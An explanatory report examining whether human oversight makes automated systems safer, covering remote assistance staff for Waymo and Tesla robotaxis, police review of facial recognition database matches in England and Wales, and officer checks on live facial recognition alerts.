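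Waymo's figures for Phoenix show how much the software matters. In 2019, with safety drivers, its cars had about 0.3 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles. Simulation suggests that the rate would have been about 1.1 if the drivers had never taken over. Without drivers, the rate there is now 0.30. The cars seem to do about as well alone as they did with safety drivers, although the 2019 figure is based on only two crashes and the service area has changed.

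Even so, adding a safety driver today might prevent more crashes than it caused. To have an 80% chance of detecting that safety drivers halve Waymo's current rate of injury crashes, a randomised test would need roughly 70 million miles with them and another 70 million without. This is more than ten times the supervised distance in the 2019 data. The test still wouldn't measure how the cars perform entirely alone, because Waymo's taxis can request remote assistance even without a safety driver.

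## Do remote staff make driverless cars safer?

Remote staff help free driverless cars that get stuck, but there is little evidence that they prevent crashes. In at least one case, a remote worker gave a car a wrong answer that led it to pass a school bus it had correctly stopped for. Companies don't publish how often their remote staff step in, so outsiders can't tell whether they do more good than harm.

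Remote staff do two different jobs. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice, but the vehicle still drives itself. In remote driving, the person directly controls the vehicle's steering and speed.

### Answering a question or taking the wheel

Much of what the public knows about these jobs comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Markey's office published it with the other six companies' replies.

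The letters describe remote assistance in roughly the same way:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request. At Waymo, software passes it to a free agent who is certified for that kind of question.
2. The agent sees the car's surroundings through its cameras and other sensors. At Motional and Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, the agent also sees what the car intends to do.
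3. The agent replies. The reply may be a yes or no, approval of the car's plan, or a suggested path around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the reply with what its sensors now detect, decides whether to follow it, and does the steering and braking itself.

At Waymo this takes seconds on average, and the company says that its cars settle most questions before the agent has answered.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely on the road, and Tesla calls this a last resort in its letter. The operator first tries milder commands, such as a reboot or a short nudge forwards or backwards. If those fail, the software checks the connection and the state of the car, then hands over control. Tesla writes in one part of the letter that the car must be stationary at handover and in another that it may be moving at up to 2 mph. The operator can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

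Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can make it creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the way. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Delay is a much bigger problem for a remote driver than for a remote assistant. At Motional, the picture takes about 300 milliseconds to reach the office and the reply takes about 80 to get back. If somebody drove over a connection like that, a car at 30 mph would travel five metres before even an instant reaction had any effect. At 10 mph it would travel 1.7 metres, which is one reason to keep remote drivers slow. When an assistant advises a stationary car, the delay hardly matters compared with the few seconds it takes to look at the picture and answer. The scene can still change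 in those seconds, so the car has to check again before it moves.

A remote worker also sees only what the sensors pick up, and usually joins after a situation has begun. Waymo's agents answer a question and return to a pool rather than monitoring particular cars, so an agent may know nothing about the minute before the request. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process, but a Waymo agent has no similar chance to prepare.

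On the other hand, unlike the driver on the motorway, these agents don't have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens. They also mostly see the cases that the car's software flags as uncertain, but this doesn't help when the software makes an error with high confidence, because the staff are never alerted to it.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The road has two lanes in each direction with no barrier between them, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

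NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the safety board's preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo approaching a school bus from the opposite direction as students boarded. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and while it waited, a fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them hit anyone.

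This override was harmful, and unusual because the car's system had requested the agent's input. The car had correctly stopped, but the agent's answer led it to do something illegal and dangerous. A wrong "yes" would have been far less serious, because it would only have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left.

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report on his inquiry, cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The assurance is probably true of some dangers. Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it, and a car can detect a cyclist regardless of what the remote agent says. But the car in Austin requested help with the bus because it couldn't reliably identify what it was detecting, so it had little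 to check the agent's answer against.

In his report, Markey also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether the picture the agent saw was out of date. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan. The stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it drove past, so a delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't have hidden them.

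The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent said "No" or what the agent could see. Waymo judges its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage hasty answers, but nothing published connects this with the mistake. The investigation could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the board may not name a probable cause before 2027.

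### The bus incidents that led to the recall

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before that morning. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a bus with its stop arm out. In November, Austin's school district complained of five more incidents that month, after Waymo had updated its software. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the district, who wrote that one car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused.

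On 10 December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix the fault with new software, which it said it had finished installing on 17 November. A year later, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after that date, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The total number of incidents NHTSA identified is not public. Waymo says its cars have had no citations since March 2026.

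The software repair may have failed, but new software in the car can't correct a remote agent who wrongly answers "No", so at least one of the later incidents needs a different remedy. Nobody has published how many of the cars requested remote help before they passed a bus, so we can't tell how many incidents were due to the car and how many to the staff.

Waymo is confident that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do, and five human drivers did pass the bus on East Oltorf Street. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disagrees in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He cites a rough calculation that Waymo's record on these violations is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Settling the disagreement would require data on how often each group meets a stopped bus.

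### Tesla's remote drivers

By October 2026, Tesla had reported five collisions in which a remote operator was driving one of its robotaxis:

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A kerb, then a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
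| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

The speed in Houston comes from Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. The other details come from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by Electrek. For the two August collisions, Tesla reported only property damage. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that the first two cars had a safety monitor on board but no passengers. In the July 2025 case, the monitor had asked for help because the car wouldn't move. The remote operator sped up, turned left, and drove it over the kerb.

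These five collisions make up about one in seven of Tesla's 36 robotaxi incident reports, but they don't show how dangerous remote driving is, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take control. Five collisions would be one in every hundred attempts if the operators had taken over 500 times, but one in ten thousand if they had done so 50,000 times. Even the rate wouldn't by itself show that the operators drive badly, because they take over only when a car is stuck and everything else has failed, often in a tight space, such as the gap between a concrete mixer and the parked SUV in Dallas. A fair test would compare them with a person who walked up to the same car and drove it out.

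The collision speeds suggest that the 10 mph limit works. The two fastest collisions happened close to that limit. A car that hits a dumpster at 1 mph does little harm, though it might injure a person standing in the same place.

### What remote staff are good for

Without remote staff, a driverless car would have to wait for someone to come to it whenever it met a scene it couldn't interpret. Motional gives the example of a blocked pick-up area, where a remote agent may suggest two lane changes to get around the queue. A stopped car can cause harm by blocking an ambulance or forcing other drivers to swerve. In Austin, a police officer had to leave the response to a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

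Remote staff also help after a crash. When a Waymo hit the girl in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A separate team at Waymo does this kind of work, and also talks to passengers and arranges towing.

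Remote staff had no part in the braking, and couldn't have. Waymo states in its letter that requests for assistance aren't designed to help a car avoid a collision in real time. If remote staff prevent crashes, they probably do it indirectly, by keeping cars from staying stopped in traffic or by choosing a better way around an obstacle. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, which is already included in Waymo's driverless crash rates.

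### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some also asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo explained in a filing with a California regulator that the cars wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly. This time the requests came faster than the staff could handle them.

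At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a March 2026 hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. (Some news outlets misreported this as 1,600 stalled cars, about twice as many as Waymo had in the area.) Fire engines and city buses got stuck behind the stopped cars. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. City crews moved many of the cars themselves.

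A small staff can normally serve a large fleet because the cars need help at different times. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If each agent takes 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 140 a minute, which may be plenty on an ordinary day. But if 829 cars request help at once, the last one waits about six minutes, and it may need help again at the next dark traffic signal. The real waits would depend on how many agents were certified to handle that type of request.

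Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is hard if the system handles each car's request separately.

Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then announced an update that would let them cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive, presumably with fewer requests to remote agents. The update is a clear improvement if agents nearly always approved such requests, but it removes a useful check if they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of cross traffic. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing the share of requests that agents refused.

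Waiting for an answer is therefore not always a safe default. The car should have kept waiting beside the school bus, but waiting was the problem when it was at a dark junction with a fire engine behind it.

### What the companies disclosed, and what they didn't

Markey asked each company where its remote staff work, whether they can drive the cars, and how long messages take to travel one way:

| Company | Where the staff work | Can they drive the car? | Delay, one way |
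|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
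| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 ms |

About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences and learn the road rules where the cars drive, but they don't handle the most complex incidents. Working conditions differ between companies. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of less than eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

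None of the seven companies would say how often its staff intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its cars perform. A few pages later, it called the same data a trade secret that would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. It is hard to see how both can be true. Waymo also declined to describe any incidents to which remote assistance had contributed, and Tesla left that question out of its reply. Motional said remote assistance had not contributed to any crashes or near misses.

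Markey's report treats frequent requests for remote help as a sign that the cars aren't really autonomous. How often the answers are wrong seems to me more important, and a count of requests wouldn't show that. Waymo provides more than 400,000 trips a week. If each trip led to one answer that the car acted on, and agents were right 99.9% of the time, they would give about 400 wrong answers a week. If only one trip in a hundred led to such an answer, they would give about four. Most of the wrong answers would probably be harmless, such as sending a car the long way around some cones.

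Motional reported that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles. Only 6% are now, because the cars have become better at it. That leaves staff with a different and perhaps harder mix of problems. But these percentages don't show how many sessions there were.

### Rules for remote staff

Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance. It noted research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but knew of no study that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance. In March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on legislation.

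Some narrower rules do exist. In their letters, Zoox cites a California regulation on training, and Nuro says that the state reviews its California-based remote staff and adds them to the company's permits. Zoox also operates under a federal exemption that allows remote guidance and requires training and reporting. In July 2026, according to Walford, NHTSA gave developers until the end of the month to stop their cars from repeatedly getting in the way of emergency crews, though this concerned the cars' behaviour more than the staff's.

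A consortium of companies published the industry's own guidance in 2023. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme against it in 2025 and confirmed that the agents advise the cars and don't drive them. However, an audit of training and procedures can't show how often the agents' answers are right, and this one came before the mistake in Austin.

The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations when it finishes the Austin investigation, but it can't make anyone follow them. Koopman lists several earlier NTSB recommendations on vehicle automation, going back to 2015, where the board rated the response from NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable.

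## Can police reviewers tell a false face match from a true one?

Police reviewers often can't tell a false face match from a true one. The software picks people who look like the person in the picture, so reviewers may find it very hard to tell an innocent man on its list from the culprit. In experiments, specialist face examiners did much better than other staff, but the investigator who decides whether to make an arrest rarely has their training.

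### How a search works

Police forces in England and Wales can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes roughly this sequence:

1. An investigator gets a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, from a source such as CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media.
2. The software compares the face with the custody photographs and gives each one a similarity score.
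3. It returns the closest photographs, in order, as a candidate list.
4. A trained operator compares these with the probe image by eye and decides whether any of them shows the same person.
5. If one does, the operator passes it to the investigator, who is supposed to look again and find other evidence before acting on it.

The police can also set a threshold, the minimum score a photograph needs to get onto the list. Without one, the software returns somebody every time, even if the thief isn't in the database.

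A similarity score of 0.9 doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the two pictures show the same man, though people sometimes describe the score as a probability. If the thief isn't in the database, the chance that the top candidate is the thief is zero, however high the score. For this reason, British police are supposed to treat a match as intelligence (a lead to follow up), not as evidence.

### Why the wrong man looks right

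Suppose only one custody photograph in 100,000 shows a stranger who looks enough like the thief to fool a careful officer. A database of 19 million would then contain about 190 of them, and the software would put them near the top of its list.

Resemblance is much better evidence when the police have found a suspect without a face search. If a shop manager names a former employee who turns out to look like the thief in the video, the resemblance would be quite a coincidence if he were innocent. But if the police found him by searching millions of photographs for a resemblance, he would look like the thief even if he were innocent.

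A photo line-up doesn't solve this problem. The witness sees the suspect's photograph among several others, usually of people who fit her description of the culprit. In a fair line-up of six, a witness who guesses picks an innocent suspect one time in six. But if the software selected the suspect, it did so because he resembles the culprit's actual face, while the others only have to fit a description such as "thirties, heavy build, short dark hair". A witness who remembers the culprit fairly well may therefore be more likely to pick an innocent lookalike than a witness who remembers nothing, so her choice adds little to the software's match.

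A line-up adds even less if the witness saw only the video. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. His old driving licence photograph had come ninth on the software's list. The police had then shown a line-up of six pictures, including his, to a security contractor, who picked him out. She hadn't been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the same footage, so she was repeating the comparison that the software and its operator had already made.

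### Choosing from the software's list

Most people aren't good at comparing strangers' faces, although they recognise their friends easily, even in bad photographs. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using the system that Australia's passport office used to look for fraudulent applications. Participants saw one photograph and eight candidates that the software had selected from a large passport database. They had to find the same person or decide that none of the candidates matched.

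Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. In a second experiment, passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. A small group of specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate, but were still wrong in roughly three cases out of ten.

The passport officers' result suggests that doing the job every day doesn't teach people to do it well, perhaps because they rarely find out whether they were right. The examiners' advantage is more encouraging, but the experiment can't show how much of it comes from training, since people with a talent for faces may be more likely to become examiners.

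The software in this experiment is also more than a decade old. Current software nearly always ranks the right person first when the pictures are good and the person is in the database, so a reviewer would seldom need to search through eight faces. She would still have to notice when the right person is missing and the first face belongs to a lookalike. Better software doesn't obviously make that easier, because it may also find closer lookalikes.

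### What seeing the computer's answer does

A police operator knows that the software picked every face on the list. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how this kind of knowledge affects people's judgment. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some saw a label giving an earlier decision, "same" or "different", supposedly made by a computer or another person, while others saw no label.

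The labels shifted the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the scale, toward a match when they had been told the pair was one. Labels from a person had as much influence as labels from a computer, although the volunteers had said they trusted people less at this task.

The labels didn't make volunteers worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, so the volunteers were apparently still looking at the faces. But the labels did change how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match. After a "same" label, they accepted more true matches and more false ones. That can help if most of the labels are right, but it makes a reviewer less useful for catching false matches, which is the main reason to have a reviewer.

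*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged pairs of faces with help from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. The system's accuracy was based on that of a real, modern algorithm on the same pairs. People did considerably better with the system than without it, but they were never as accurate as the system alone. They accepted many of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers.

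In one version, the system made mistakes only on pairs that more than 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Participants still often failed to correct these mistakes. This can't be explained only by people and the system tending to make the same errors, so many participants must have given up a judgment they would otherwise have got right.

Carragher and Hancock's participants were not police officers, and they judged single pairs of faces rather than lists of candidates. A police operator can also take longer and study details such as scars or the shape of an ear, but police pictures are often much worse than laboratory ones.

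### Averaging two opinions

The best evidence for combining people with face recognition software comes from Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They gave 20 difficult pairs of faces to 184 people and four algorithms. The professionals had up to three months and could use their usual tools. Everybody rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that it showed the same person to certain that it didn't.

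The score below is the chance that a random matching pair got a higher rating than a random non-matching one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Who judged the faces | Score (median for people) |
|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, trained for quicker comparisons | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers (untrained people with a talent for faces) | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
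| Students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |
| One examiner averaged with the best algorithm | 1.0 |

In two years, the algorithms improved from a student's level to slightly above a typical examiner's. Yet combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave a median score of 1.0, better than either alone or two examiners together, evidently because people and software made different mistakes.

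The examiners never saw the algorithm's answer, so they could not override it. Phillips and colleagues averaged the examiners' ratings with the algorithm's afterwards. A police operator, by contrast, sees the software's ranking before she decides, so she can be swayed by it, as Howard's volunteers were.

Another difficulty is that the pairs in the test did not come from a search. When an operator looks at a false candidate from a search, the software has already given that face an unusually high similarity score. That score is the error, so it can't also correct it, and averaging it with the operator's rating would help only if the operator was confident enough that the faces were different.

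### How good the police software is

The Police National Database uses a 2020 version of an algorithm from the company Cognitec, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this algorithm on pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras. The laboratory, Britain's national centre for measurement, mixed the volunteers' photographs with about 180,000 real custody images.

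In 3,513 searches for somebody who was in the database, the software put the right person first 3,510 times. Searches for people who weren't in the database were more revealing. With the threshold at 0.9, none of them returned a false candidate, but the software also missed about 8% of the people who were there. With the threshold at 0.8, false candidates appeared, and they were much more common for some groups:

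| Ethnicity | False candidates at 0.8 | Correct matches at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% of searches | 91% of searches |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

For Black women the false-candidate rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. People under 42 also had higher rates than older people.

The replacement algorithm, from Idemia, did better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, over a range of thresholds, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned no matches for people who weren't. A human reviewer could not have improved on those results with pictures like these.

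But the faces in the pictures were in focus and unobstructed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a shop camera might capture a blurred face from above, under a cap. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, so it contains many more potential lookalikes. For both reasons, the results are weak evidence of how often the software finds the wrong person in a real investigation.

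False candidates mainly harm people already in the database, not the person in the probe image. Someone can be in the database because of an arrest that led to nothing. Police inspectors found that forces had also kept some custody images they should have deleted, and these still came up in searches.

### The dispute over the threshold

In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's early findings that the software was biased. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and within weeks the chiefs lowered the threshold again. Wilding and Boffey uncovered the reversal from internal documents and reported it in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

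So three-quarters of the searches that used to produce a lead no longer did. The harm depends on how many of the missing leads were correct. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.9 kept about 92% of true matches. If the police used a similar threshold and their pictures were as good, most of the missing leads must have been false. But if their pictures are much worse, true matches would also get low scores, and the higher threshold would have hidden many real culprits. The inspectors say the change reduced both false positives and successful matches, but nobody seems to have published how many of each.

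The police and the Home Office have refused to disclose the current threshold. The Home Office says that, at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. It did so in only 92% of searches at a threshold of 0.9, so the current threshold is probably lower.

In a statement carried by DESIblitz, the police chiefs' lead for the database defended the return to the old threshold as a way to protect the public from dangerous people. She was confident that existing safeguards, including training and guidance for users, protected people from the bias. Her argument is reasonable if reviewers reject nearly all the extra lookalikes. But the laboratory explicitly excluded human review from its test, and the experiments described above give little reason to assume reviewers are that good.

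A lower threshold also makes reviewers' job harder. It adds candidates that the software scores as less similar, some of whom are the real culprit in a poor picture and others innocent. Because the software is biased, reviewers have to reject more false candidates from some ethnic groups than from others. Even if they were equally careful with everybody, they would wrongly accept more innocent Black and Asian people as matches.

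### What the inspectors found in 2026

The Home Office asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how forces use these searches. HMICFRS published its review in November 2026 after visiting seven forces and the National Crime Agency. In its announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, it called the technology a valuable tool but warned that forces need to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

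The human check was weakest after the operator had passed the match to investigators. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and others knew but did too little to corroborate it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the software that they took "inappropriate investigative action", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

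Experienced investigators generally understood the limits of the facial recognition software. Less experienced ones often didn't, and they were also more likely to request searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Checking matches therefore depends a good deal on the officers least prepared to do it.

A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of the officers in a Home Office survey published alongside the review thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. The 779 database users who chose to respond were 13% of those eligible and may not be typical.

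Some users also searched with pictures that no software could handle well, including blurred images and images containing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Blur hides the details that would distinguish the culprit from a lookalike, which makes the software more likely to make an error and the reviewer less able to catch it.

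Audits ought to catch some of these problems. Each force is supposed to have an auditor check 1% of its search records. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, two had audited the required 1% and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and the other 22 sent in incomplete figures or none.

A year earlier, the Home Office had assured Wilding and Boffey that nobody would take further action "without trained officers carefully reviewing results". The inspectors found that forces can't demonstrate that such reviews happen every time, but the findings don't show that the reviews are rare.

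### Two people whom the check didn't protect

In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away. According to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, he offered the officers evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but they took him into custody anyway. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says the police held him for nine hours. His photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out.

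The force has said that its officers compared the pictures themselves before the arrest. Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger than he does. If both are right, the human check failed even though the two faces weren't especially alike. Officers then had a second chance to correct the mistake without relying on faces, by calling Choudhury's employer before taking him away.

The case of Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, took much longer to correct. In July 2025, US marshals arrested her for bank fraud committed in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. Facial recognition software had linked her to a surveillance picture of the fraudster. According to the local broadcaster WDAY, a Fargo detective then looked at Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs and concluded that her face, build and hair matched.

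The detective may have seen this as corroboration, but more photographs of the same woman can only confirm that she resembles the suspect, and anyone the software finds is likely to. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The case against her then collapsed on Christmas Eve. The police could have asked for those records before arresting her.

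In both cases, the error came to light through information about where the suspect had been. An officer can check an alibi without being good at recognizing faces, but private information of this kind helps only if someone obtains it.

### What nobody writes down

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors, as of March 2026. Most of those arrested were Black. An error rate can't be calculated from this count, because nobody knows how many searches American police have made or how many arrests followed. The count is probably too low, because a case usually becomes known only if the suspect can prove his innocence, learns that software was involved, and finds an interested lawyer or journalist. Some innocent people may have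 pleaded guilty without learning how the police found them.

British figures have the same weakness. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Reviewers may have been doing well, or forces may not have been looking for errors. British police make more than 300,000 search requests a year. If reviewers wrongly passed on a lookalike in one search in a thousand, investigators would get about 300 innocent suspects a year. They would presumably rule out most of them before an arrest.

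According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the government had asked the inspectors to find out whether the software's bias had affected anyone. The inspectors could not determine for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Many forces did not even have the records to show whether the searches helped them solve crimes.

A fair assessment of the reviewers would also require knowing how many of the candidates they rejected were innocent lookalikes and how many were real culprits. Forces seldom find this out. The inspectors want police chiefs to set requirements for data on these searches by the end of 2027. For those data to show whether reviewers help, forces would also need to record the rejected candidates and later check some of them against what they have learned about who committed the crime.

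## Does an officer's check stop false alerts from cameras and sensors?

An officer's check stops some false alerts, but in London's latest full year of figures, six of the ten people cameras wrongly flagged still had to explain themselves to the police. The check can't find wanted people the software misses. It also fails when the alert is right but the police record behind it is wrong.

### From the camera to the street

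A UK government guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes roughly this sequence for live facial recognition:

1. Police draw up a watchlist of people they want to find, then put up signs and switch on a camera, often on top of a van.
2. Software compares every passing face with the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score.
3. If a score reaches the threshold, the software sends the camera image and the watchlist photograph to officers nearby.
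4. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether they show the same person.
5. If she thinks they do, she approaches him and talks to him. She may then arrest him, let him go, or check that he is obeying a court order.

During step 4 he is walking away, at about 80 metres a minute.

The officer in effect checks the alert twice, first by comparing the faces and then by talking to the person. Most people are bad at comparing strangers' faces. The conversation is a better check because it brings in information the software didn't have, such as a name and a bank card. Officers in Western Australia also consider the similarity score, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. As with a database search, a high score doesn't show that the match is correct.

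Neither check can catch a wanted person who doesn't trigger an alert. In 2023 tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the software used by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) flagged people on the watchlist 89% of the time. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true. If the software also flagged 89% of listed people on the street, it missed about 255 of them, roughly 25 for each of the 10 false alerts. The real number may be higher, because crowds and partly covered faces make the software less accurate.

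### Nine mistakes in a million faces, or in 292 alerts

In a trial from June to October 2026, Western Australia's police used cameras that scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force reports an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the share of scanned faces that led to an incorrect alert. For an officer who has just received an alert, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that were incorrect, which is 3.1%. Interim figures in Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* show the same gap. The eight incorrect alerts at that point were 0.0009% of 905,000 faces but 3.8% of 209 alerts.

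The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on what fraction of the crowd is on the watchlist, because false alerts increase with the number of faces scanned and true alerts increase with the number of listed people who walk past.

| Police force and period | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
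| Met, September 2024–September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police, February–July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The British Transport Police had the lowest rate of false alerts per face and the highest per alert. They scanned faces at some of London's busiest railway stations, and their only alert in six months was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. One alert is far too few to estimate a rate, but another London trial makes a useful comparison. In Croydon, the Met scanned almost half a million faces in six months and also counted one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England*. Yet it made 173 arrests there, as Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports. The software may have been equally accurate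 in both places, but far more people on the watchlist evidently walked past the cameras in Croydon. (The Met has not released its full evaluation of that trial.)

### What officers did with ten false alerts

The best published evidence on this check comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The cameras wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none of them.

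If officers left the four alone because they had compared the pictures, the visual check caught 40% of the false alerts. But the Met doesn't give the reason, and some of the four may have disappeared into the crowd. With only ten cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. By the Met's account, officers then cleared the other six by talking to them.

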